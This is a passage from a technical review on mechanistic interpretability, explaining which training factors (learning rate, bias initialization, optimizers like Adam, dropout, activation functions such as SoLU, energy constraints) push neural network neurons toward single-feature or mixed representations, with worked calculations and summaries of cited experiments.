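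A weight's growth is proportional to its size, but the penalty isn't, so large weights grow while small ones shrink. If we ignore interference, the threshold between them is $\lambda / (1 - \|W_i\|^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 as the squared length grows from 0.9 to 0.95. It keeps rising until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start, so the feature ends up with a single neuron.

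Two features collide if their largest starting weights are on the same neuron. Every neuron is equally likely to have a given feature's largest weight, so any two features collide with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

For 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons this is about 500 pairs.

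Not every collision lasts. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features can stay. Half of all collisions have opposite signs, which gives roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. For 1,000 features, the estimates are:

| Neurons | Colliding pairs | Polysemantic neurons |
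|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A layer with ten neurons per feature would still have about 25 mixed neurons. Reducing the expected number to one would require about 250,000 neurons.

The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons closely followed this formula, which predicts 64 for the narrowest layer and 4 for the widest. Two features with weights of 1 and −1 on one neuron are reconstructed without error and incur the same penalty as two features on separate neurons. Once training reaches such a solution, moving the features to separate neurons would not lower the loss.

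This tie depends on the features never occurring together. A reader commenting on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that mixing would fall sharply if features sometimes co-occurred. The team replied that most unrelated features co-occur very rarely, but agreed that the effect needs measuring. In this model, occasional co-occurrence might not separate two features that already share a neuron. One of them would have to grow a weight on a new neuron, and that weight would start below the threshold, so the penalty would shrink it again.

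A more serious limitation is that ordinary language model training doesn't normally include the penalty. Lecomte and colleagues find that noise in the neurons can also lead to accidental sharing. The kind of noise should matter, because normally distributed noise of equal strength in every neuron looks the same after any rotation of the axes, so it can't by itself favour individual neurons in a linear hidden layer.

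*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, cites a hypothesis by Marshall and Kirchner about another way noise might mix features. The noise comes from dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. If dropout switches off each neuron 10 percent of the time, a feature with one neuron disappears in 10 percent of cases, but a feature copied onto two neurons disappears in only 1 percent. These copies use up spare neurons, so features may have to share neurons even in a layer that looks wide enough. Dropout can't be a general explanation for mixed neurons in language models, because developers train many of these models without it.

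If accidents of this kind are common, widening the layer is an inefficient remedy. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests instead splitting a mixed neuron by copying it, halving both output vectors so that their sum equals the original, adding a little noise to the input weights and continuing training. Ideally each copy would then specialise in one of the features, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

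### The same loss with very different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues' networks had twice as many ReLU neurons as features, more than enough for each feature to have its own neuron. In the main experiment, each feature appeared in one of every 64 inputs, so a typical input contained eight features.

Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could measure exactly how mixed each neuron was. They presented every feature alone at full strength and calculated

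$$r_i = \frac{\text{activation of neuron } i \text{ for its strongest feature}}{\text{sum of its activations over all features}}$$

They called a neuron monosemantic if $r_i$ was above 0.999. A neuron that responds equally to two features would score 0.5.

Runs with different learning rates (the step size $\eta$) ended at almost exactly the same loss, but higher learning rates gave many more monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for most of the 512 features, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't work out how these networks solved the task. In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the last four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

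Where a feature had two neurons, the second improved the output rather than duplicating the first. With 512 features in 64 mixtures, a weak signal for one feature is often only interference from others. A single ReLU neuron can ignore weak signals and respond in proportion to stronger ones. A second neuron lets the network change the slope again, so its output also stays close to the true value when the feature is clearly present.

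The team tentatively concluded that the clean and mixed solutions lie in separate basins, meaning regions of weight space from which training leads to different minima. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, the neurons should have kept changing after the loss levelled off, but they mostly didn't. Early training therefore probably determines which kind of solution a network reaches.

Work on larger networks suggests why a higher learning rate might help. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data at each step. Large steps keep the loss at a plateau for a long time, which keeps the sampling noise strong. They argue that this noise tends to shrink the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. A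 ReLU neuron's input weights have zero gradient whenever the neuron is off, so the noise favours neurons that fire on fewer examples.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that 50 to 60 percent of neurons in the last part of an image classifier were typically active after training with small steps, compared with 10 to 20 percent after training with large ones. They counted neurons with nearly identical activity as one. In their simplest networks, large steps without sampling noise generally weren't enough to produce a similar effect. They present their explanation as a conjecture for networks as complex as the classifier. The explanation also concerns how often neurons fire, and a neuron that fires rarely can still respond to several rare features.

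### Starting with every neuron off

Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative constants $b$, which suppress interference, while the polysemantic ones had positive constants.

They therefore lowered all the constants by 1 before training. Each neuron's input was initially about 1/8 in size, much too small to overcome this, so no neuron fired, every gradient was zero, and training couldn't start. They then applied a small weight decay to the constants alone, which shrank them slowly towards zero until some neurons fired and ordinary learning began. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so that the finished network would be at a minimum of the original loss.

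Even at low learning rates, training then produced highly monosemantic networks with a similar loss. A likely reason is that as a neuron's constant rises, the neuron first fires for the inputs that best match its weights, so its first gradients come from a few features. A neuron that starts with a constant of zero gets gradients from nearly all the features at once.

Starting values below about $-\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that contain a given feature, worked about as well as −1. The speed of the decay mattered more. When features were very rare, the network learned them so slowly that the constants had nearly returned to zero before the loss started to fall, and fewer clean neurons formed. Slower decay helped but required longer training. Like ordinary training, the method works less well for rare features because they give few signals.

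The team also varied the number of neurons:

| Neurons for 512 features | Loss with the negative start, compared with an ordinary start |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | about the same |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

With more neurons than features, the ordinary initialization produced more mixed neurons and missed a slightly better solution. With fewer neurons than features, the negative initialization still produced many more single-feature neurons than the ordinary one, with little or no increase in loss. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't fully determine how mixed they are.

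Wider layers had more single-feature neurons but needed more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but doing so raised the loss so much that a fully connected layer did better with the same amount of computation.

Even the cleanest networks kept a small group of very mixed neurons. There were 65 with 64 input mixtures, 33 with 32, and 130 with 128. Together they slightly raised the output for each feature in proportion to its apparent strength. This correction is the same for all features and passes through the 64 inputs, so about 64 neurons can compute it. Giving every feature its own neuron for this purpose would make little sense, so these mixed neurons are probably part of a good solution.

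The clean solutions also depended on inputs containing few features. As that number grew, mixed neurons gradually replaced clean ones. When a typical input contained about 128 features, twice the number of mixtures, almost no clean neurons remained. At that point, the network couldn't recover the features exactly with any number of neurons, because the mixtures didn't contain enough information.

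On the absolute-value task, where the networks had 2,048 neurons, those with fewer mixed neurons had a lower loss, so training had settled on worse solutions in the others. Starting with negative constants often didn't prevent this without a higher learning rate or slower decay, perhaps because the task is harder and the network needs more time to learn it while the constants are still negative.

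### Why neurons settle on single features

Nothing in these experiments proves that gradient descent will find clean neurons, even with a good start. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that it does for one class of problems. The network has to learn a sum of $P$ functions, each of which depends on the input along only one direction:

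$$f(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} a_p \, \sigma(v_p \cdot x)$$

The directions $v_p$ are orthogonal, and $a_p$ is the strength of the $p$-th function. The network has one layer of neurons with the same nonlinearity $\sigma$, and SGD trains it to minimise squared error.

At the start, every neuron overlaps slightly with every direction. Larger overlaps grow faster, so a neuron that starts with a slightly larger overlap with one direction eventually aligns with it almost completely. This removes the error from that direction, so other neurons stop growing toward it. Ren and colleagues prove that on the order of $P \log P$ neurons are enough for every direction to have its own neuron. The extra neurons make it likely that each direction has at least one neuron that starts with a large enough overlap, and the unused ones stay close to zero.

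Weak features, meaning those with a small effect on the output, take much longer to learn. If the strengths fall as $1/p^\beta$, the time until a neuron finds the $p$-th feature grows as $p^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the hundredth feature takes about 100 times as long as the strongest. Rarity has a similar consequence. Stopping training early leaves the weak features out of the network rather than mixing them into the neurons that already work.

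The proof requires normally distributed inputs, very small starting weights and a particular class of symmetric nonlinearities. In its setting, every feature affects every input, unlike the sparse features of language.

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses sparse features and finds that gradient descent gets close to clean neurons but doesn't reach them. In its model, each input combines about $k$ of $d$ possible features with noise, and the network assigns the input one of two labels. The network has somewhat more neurons than features, and its constants become more negative during training. Neurons with a small initial advantage for one feature again grow towards it. Some neurons start with an advantage for several features and may keep a few of those features, much as in the accidental collisions. But enough neurons specialise that every feature gets at least one.

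Later in training, these specialised neurons also pick up a small amount of every other feature. Apart from constant factors, the weights of a neuron for feature $j$ become

$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d} \sum_{j' \neq j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}$$

where $M_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $w^*_j$ is its effect on the correct label. The sum is a dense residue of all the other features. It accumulates because its direction agrees with the correct label on average, so each gradient step adds a little of it. Gradient descent adds this direction even though it isn't needed in the finished network. Starting the neurons at exactly clean weights doesn't prevent the residue either.

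On ordinary inputs the residue hardly matters. Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which 27 are present at a time, and set the constant factors to 1. Each unrelated feature then has a weight of 0.0027 in the neuron, and the effects of the few that are present mostly cancel out. But an attacker can change all 10,000 features by 0.002 each, choosing the sign of each change so that the effects add up. This changes the input by only about a fifth of its length, but makes the residue's effect on the neuron's input sum about 20 times as large as usual. Because every neuron has a similar residue, such a change can make the network give the wrong label.

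Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, removes the residue. A network without the residue can label the original data just as well, so ordinary training had missed an available, cleaner solution. In image classifiers, Allen-Zhu and Li found that adversarial training changed most neurons' weights only moderately, and much less than ordinary training had changed them from their random start. In one example, the image that most activated a neuron changed from a car mixed with other patterns to a purer car.

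The mixing that remains is mild. Anyone who labelled this neuron from ordinary pictures would call it a car neuron and would usually be right, although its weights also contain traces of every other feature.

More recent experiments found clean neurons without a penalty, a special starting value or adversarial training. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with one layer of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters. Of the 60 input numbers, 25 showed which cluster an example came from, another 25 each determined the output in one cluster, and the last ten were irrelevant. A good network therefore has to recognise the cluster and use the right number for it.

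They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the two numbers that matter for one cluster. They then checked whether more than half of its activity, measured by squared activation, came from that cluster. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated neurons, and the last column multiplies the two percentages before it:

| Neuron type | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised neurons with most activity from their cluster | Both, as a share of active neurons |
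|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

Neurons with randomised weights almost never met the standard for specialisation, so these numbers aren't due to chance. But even though the layer had about 160 neurons for each cluster, most active neurons of every type failed to meet both standards. The requirement that more than half of a neuron's activity come from one cluster is also much looser than Jermyn and colleagues' threshold of 0.999. The type of neuron clearly matters, and the gated types, which many current language models use, did best. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that gated networks also needed fewer examples to learn the task.

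### Which mixed neurons are accidents?

A mixed neuron could have formed by accident or because the layer was short of room. Shi and colleagues point out that labelling the neurons can't distinguish these cases, because labels don't show how many features a decoder could recover or how the features' directions overlap. Retraining is a more direct test. If a small change to training produces cleaner neurons without raising the loss, the original mixing wasn't necessary.

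Jermyn and colleagues' absolute-value task is the best evidence that training can miss clean neurons, because the mixed networks had a higher loss than the clean ones. A higher learning rate, or one that decayed more slowly, was enough to find the better solutions. In the feature-recovery task, mixed and clean networks of the same width had almost the same loss, so gradient descent had missed little improvement in loss. There, too, a higher learning rate or negative initial biases produced clean neurons. Feature purification is a similar case, although adversarial training is a bigger change and optimises for resistance to attack as well as accuracy.

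Replacing gradient descent on a single overall loss would be a much larger change. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and Yao (2026) trained each layer with its own objective on the internal representations of CLIP, a model of images and text. They obtained monosemantic neurons without a sparsity constraint. Their method also sends different classes of image along different routes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

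The theories differ widely on how much room is enough. For 1,000 features, Lecomte and colleagues' formula requires about 250,000 neurons to bring the expected number of mixed neurons down to one, while Ren and colleagues' result requires about 7,000, ignoring constant factors. The main difference is whether sharing causes errors. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, two features with opposite signs can share a neuron without causing any. In Ren and colleagues' problem, a neuron that points between two directions computes the wrong function for both, so every input pushes it toward one of them during training.

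Language is probably closer to the case where sharing a neuron causes little error, at least for rare features. Suppose two unrelated features each appear on one token in a thousand and share a neuron with opposite signs. This causes an error only when both are present, which happens on one token in a million. With 16,384 tokens per step, training produces a signal to separate them only about once every 61 steps.

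## What pushes a network towards neuron-aligned codes?

In a layer with plenty of neurons, neuron-aligned and distributed codes often have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which one training produces. Other parts of the design can, because they treat single neurons differently from combinations of neurons. The nonlinearity does this in every MLP layer, and the optimiser or a penalty on activity may do it too.

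### Rotating a hidden layer

As in the compression model, rotating a linear hidden layer doesn't change the output if the next layer's weights undo the rotation, because the output depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. The gradients rotate along with the weights, so two networks that start a rotation apart stay the same rotation apart at every step of gradient descent, with equal losses. Normally distributed starting weights make every rotation equally likely, so a feature could end up on a single neuron only by luck, which practically never happens in a layer of thousands of neurons.

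A ReLU on each neuron breaks this symmetry. For example, consider a transformation that turns $(a, b)$ into $\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)$. If the hidden values are $(1, -1)$, applying the ReLU first gives $(1, 0)$, which the transformation turns into $(0.71, 0.71)$. Transforming first gives $(0, 1.41)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so a network usually can't rotate its neurons and still compute the same function.

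This makes the neurons a privileged basis, but features could still lie along other directions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether they line up. He trained small autoencoders, removed other sources of special axes and changed only the activation function. An ordinary tanh squashes each neuron's value separately. Bird's alternative squashes the length of the whole vector and keeps its direction:

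$$f(h) = \tanh(\|h\|) \, \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The two functions agree along each neuron's axis but differ elsewhere. Given a vector of length 1.41, the alternative returns a vector of length 0.89 whatever the direction, while the ordinary tanh returns one of length 0.89 on an axis and 1.08 halfway between two axes.

With the ordinary tanh, the representations tended to form clusters arranged around the neuron axes, while with the alternative they stayed continuous. Variants of the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, showed a similar contrast. In preliminary results, more clustering was associated with higher reconstruction error, so alignment in these networks seems to be a side effect of the activation function rather than an improvement.

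### ReLU neurons and tanh neurons

The shape of the nonlinearity also matters. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained ReLU and tanh networks on the same task. The inputs came from four random clusters, and the network had to put clusters 1 and 2 in one class and 3 and 4 in the other.

Nearly all the tanh neurons came to respond to the difference between the classes. Some ReLU neurons did too, but others distinguished between clusters within a class, which the task didn't require. During training, other groupings of the clusters became easier to read off from the ReLU networks and harder to read off from the tanh networks.

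The reason lies in how each input changes a neuron's weights $w$. Apart from the step size, the change is

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i \, f'(w \cdot x_i) \, x_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error on input $i$ multiplied by the neuron's output weight, and $f'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron should fire for clusters 1 and 2, and its weighted sum is currently 2 for cluster 1 and −0.5 for cluster 2. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so training strengthens only the response to cluster 1. A tanh has slopes of 0.07 and 0.79, so training pulls the neuron about eleven times as strongly towards cluster 2. ReLU neurons thus build on whatever preference they start with, while tanh neurons even theirs out.

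Whether the ReLU neurons are "cleaner" depends on which features we mean. If the feature is the class, the tanh neurons represent it consistently, but nearly all of them carry the same information. For many features to have their own neurons, the neurons in a layer must differ, and the ReLU encourages that. The analysis assumes fixed output weights and equal errors on all inputs, though Alleman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the output weights too.

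### Does Adam single out axes?

Adam can treat neuron axes differently even in a linear layer, because it scales each weight's steps separately. With $m$ as the running average of a weight's gradient and $v$ as that of its square, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

Suppose the first gradient for two weights is $(3, 4)$. Gradient descent moves against that direction. Adam divides 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, so it moves both weights equally, against $(1, 1)$. If we first rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes $(5, 0)$, Adam moves only the first coordinate, which is a step against $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original coordinates. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes.

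In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) proves which optimisers have this property for pairs of weight matrices whose product determines the output, as in the linear layer above. Gradient descent keeps rotated copies related by the same rotation throughout training. So do Muon and Shampoo, which rescale whole gradient matrices, and a version of Adam with one shared scale for all the weights. Ordinary Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not.

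The same structure occurs inside attention, where the scores depend on the product of two weight matrices. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such a rotation. With Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the difference between their products was 56 percent of the products' size. This shows that Adam's result depends on the axes, but not that features align with those axes.

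Evidence of alignment first came from the residual stream, where a few entries in trained models are much larger than the rest. This is surprising because every layer reads from and writes to the stream through weight matrices that could absorb a rotation, so individual entries should have no special role. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outliers among its 1,280 entries.

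They tested this by measuring the kurtosis of the vector entries at one token. If features point in random directions, the entries should look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. Removing the axis-dependent parts of the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, didn't reduce the outliers. Rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors weren't the cause either. They then trained a model in which a fixed rotation separated the residual stream from the coordinates the layers worked in. The outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the residual stream, and the loss was about the same. These results suggested that Adam was the cause, but only by eliminating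 other explanations.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, directly compared Adam with SGD plus momentum on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed near normal with SGD, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tried more optimisers on a model with 130 million parameters. One was OrthoAdam, which randomly rotates the gradients, applies Adam's rescaling and rotates the result back. The standard setup in this comparison used one normalisation scale for all entries and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing:

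| Optimiser | Change to the setup | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | none | 140 |
| RMSProp | none | 71 |
| SGD with momentum | none | 5.0 |
| SGD | none | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | none | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary softmax | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | separate normalisation scale for each entry | 381 |

The last two rows show that Adam's rescaling isn't the only possible cause of the outliers. Changing the optimiser removed them only when the architecture didn't reintroduce them.

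Other optimisers that don't rescale weights one by one also reduce outliers without making the model worse. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues replaced Adam with SOAP, which applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, their measure of kurtosis (minimum 1) fell from 61 to 5, and predictions improved slightly. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared optimisers on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found the weakest outliers with Muon. Higher learning rates, which produced cleaner neurons in some toy networks, strengthened the outliers with every optimiser tested.

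Adam does benefit from some of the usual parameter axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse after a random rotation of all its parameters together. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating the weights only within each output neuron made little difference. Adam may therefore benefit mostly from scaling updates separately for different neurons and layers.

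None of this is good evidence that Adam produces neurons with one meaning. The outliers are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and a large entry doesn't necessarily represent a recognisable feature. Kaul and colleagues found that the same entries are large whatever the input, and suspected that they represent nothing meaningful. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with the outliers, but don't present it.

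### Why mixing can cost energy

A stronger argument for single-factor neurons comes from neuroscience. A brain cell can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues prove in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that these two constraints can favour neurons that each respond to one factor, meaning a quantity that varies across inputs, such as an object's size.

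Suppose two independent factors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two neurons have to represent them. With one factor each, the neurons need a constant of 1 to avoid negative values:

$$z_1 = e_1 + 1, \qquad z_2 = e_2 + 1$$

The energy of a neuron is its mean squared activity, which equals the variance of its activity plus the square of the mean. Each neuron has a variance of 1/3 and a mean of 1, so its energy is 1.33 and the pair's total energy is 2.67.

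A rotated code keeps the same information:

$$z_1 = 0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2 + 1.4, \qquad z_2 = 0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2 + 1.4$$

Each neuron's variance is still 1/3, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. But the factors can reach their extremes together, so each constant has to be 1.4 to keep activity non-negative. Each neuron's mean squared activity is now $1/3 + 1.4^2 = 2.29$, and the total for the pair is 4.59, 72 percent more than for the aligned code. If negative activity were allowed, neither code would need a constant and the totals would be equal.

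The difference is much larger for rare features. Suppose each feature is zero on 99 percent of inputs and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each of two neurons encodes one feature, their mean squared activations add up to about 0.007. Under a 45-degree rotation, the total is about 0.51, because the neuron that encodes the difference between the features has to stay at 0.71 when neither is present. This comparison requires a neuron for each feature, so it doesn't apply when there are fewer neurons than features.

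Whittington and colleagues extend the result to networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. Their corrected theorem assumes that the neurons depend linearly on the factors and that the total size of the output weights is fixed. The published version lacked these conditions, and the result fails without them.

The theorem allows several neurons to represent the same factor. Four copies of a neuron at half strength have the same total energy as the original, since $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$. Minimising energy therefore favours neurons that each represent a single factor, but it doesn't limit how many neurons represent the same one.

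In experiments with six independent factors, linear networks separated the factors only when activity was non-negative and the loss penalised both activity and weights. Replacing these constraints with a sparsity penalty did not separate the factors. In deeper ReLU networks with nonlinear inputs, only the later layers separated them.

The pressure towards neuron-aligned codes is probably weaker in language models. Weight decay penalizes large weights, but developers don't usually add a penalty on neuron activity, and gated neurons can have strongly negative outputs.

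### When factors don't vary freely

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show that factors don't need to be fully independent for a network to learn a modular code. Modularity depends mainly on whether the factors can take their extreme values together.

For two uncorrelated factors, let $b$ be the constant a mixed neuron needs, and $b'$ and $b''$ the constants that two separate neurons need. Mixing uses less energy when

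$$b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2$$

Suppose the factors still range from −1 to 1 but their sizes never add up to more than 1, so the possible combinations form a diamond instead of a square. Separate neurons need constants of 1 each. A neuron for $e_1 + e_2$ also needs a constant of only 1, because the sum never falls below −1. Mixing is therefore favoured, since $1 < 1 + 1$. In the square, the sum can fall to −2, so the mixed neuron needs a constant of 2 and separate neurons are favoured.

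The general theorem also accounts for correlations and gives an exact condition for any dataset. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single data point changed the optimal code from separate to mixed.

They then trained ReLU networks to report which of nine regions of an image contained a lit pixel, and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, different neurons represented the two answers. Removing corner combinations from the data made the neurons mix the two answers heavily. Removing diagonal combinations, or correlating the answers while keeping the extreme combinations, had less effect. Without these penalties, the networks didn't separate the two answers even when they were independent.

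### Do selective neurons help performance?

If selective neurons improved predictions, the loss itself would favour them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average for the others. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. They added the mean score to the loss, with a sign that either rewarded or penalised selectivity.

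In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity so that the mean selectivity score fell from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At a score of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and below 0.10 it was worse. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest setting reduced it to about 25 percent.

The network could have kept its selectivity by rotating it from single neurons onto combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most class-selective weighted sums of neurons. The selectivity of these sums fell too, so rotation alone didn't explain the result.

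But class selectivity differs from monosemanticity. A neuron that responds only to wheels has one clear meaning, but its class selectivity is low because it fires for cars, buses and bicycles. Rewarding class selectivity could destroy useful neurons like this one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against forcing neurons to respond to one class, but weak evidence against neurons that respond to one feature.

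A later study found benefits from more selective features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary image features with two more selective kinds. One came from training with non-negative features and the other from a sparse autoencoder. They trained simple classifiers on each kind, using 100 ImageNet classes:

| Features | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, 90% label noise in training | Accuracy, strong noise in test images |
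|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| Non-negative | 66.8% | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1% | 45.7% | 30.7% |

The selective features were much more robust to wrong labels and somewhat more robust to noisy images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-separated features make a classifier less likely to fit the noise.

Even the non-negative features were far from monosemantic by the study's own measure. On average, the most common class made up only 12.3 percent of the images that activated a non-negative feature, compared with 1.0 percent for an ordinary feature. Scores on this measure are higher for features that match the classes, and such features should make those classes easier to learn from bad labels, so the benefit might be smaller on other tasks.

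Accuracy on clean data was nearly equal, so ordinary training would put little pressure on the network to learn the more robust features. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites conflicting results on whether monosemanticity helps or hurts language models and calls the question unsettled.

### Noise favours copies

Marshall and Kirchner hypothesise that dropout favours copying a feature across several neurons, leaving other features to share neurons. The copies needn't use more energy. At a dropout rate of 10 percent, if one neuron carries a feature at strength 1, the output has a standard deviation of 0.3. Four copies at half strength, each with half the output weight, produce the same total output with the same energy, but reduce the standard deviation to 0.15.

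The copies can all be monosemantic. Rotating two features across two neurons doesn't offer the same protection, because when one feature is present, rotation halves that feature's expected squared error from dropout but adds an equal error to the other feature.

The experiments by He and colleagues fit the idea that dropout spreads activity out. Removing dropout from a standard model raised their measure of kurtosis from 26 to 47. The measurement concerns outliers in the residual stream, so it is only indirect evidence about MLP neurons.

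When Alleman and colleagues added enough noise to the inputs during training, the tanh networks began to preserve differences between clusters, much as ReLU networks do. The noise made the class difference harder to pick out, so the neurons no longer all learned to encode it.

The table gives the direction of each pressure and the kind of support behind it.

| Pressure | Direction | Support |
|---|---|---|
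| Prediction loss | Towards sharing when neurons are scarce, often neutral otherwise | Calculations and toy experiments |
| Scarcity of neurons | Towards sharing | Proofs and toy experiments, with indirect evidence from large models |
| Nonlinearity on each neuron | Towards neuron axes, with more specialisation for ReLU than tanh | Proof that the axes differ, toy experiments on alignment |
| Adam | Towards large values on single axes, with unclear effects on meaning | Proof that the axes matter, experiments on language models |
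| Energy cost with non-negative activity | Towards one factor per neuron, if factors can reach their extremes together | Proof for linear codes, toy experiments |
| Noise and dropout | Towards copies, and towards sharing if copies use up the neurons | Calculations and toy experiments |

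## What happens when a network is forced to be sparse?

Ordinary training does not limit how a network spreads its features over neurons. Several teams have added limits by changing the activation function, removing most of the weights or letting only a few neurons fire at a time. They tested whether this makes individual neurons easier to interpret and what drawbacks it has.

### Making neurons compete

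In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's activation depends only on its own weighted sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete. If $z_i$ is the weighted sum of neuron $i$, its activation becomes

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so a neuron with a large sum gets most of the total and leaves the others with fractions near zero. If four neurons have sums of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron's activation is about 3.8. If all four sums are 1, each activation is only 0.25. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

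The team trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading texts on which it fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60 percent of neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35 percent in the ordinary models. Neurons in the first layers, which the team had hardly been able to interpret before, became much clearer. For example, three separate neurons fired for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

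At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent. The evaluators judged 60 neurons from each model, so the difference is about five neurons and could be chance. The team suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

With the new activation function alone, the models predicted only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. When a LayerNorm was added after the activation function, they performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

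But LayerNorm also makes mixed codes possible again. It gives the same output for a vector and for that vector shrunk to a tenth of its size, so a pattern weakened by the competition returns to full strength whenever no single neuron dominates. One of the researchers checked this by hand-sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but it is consistent with the loss figures, which show that performance recovered when mixing was possible again.

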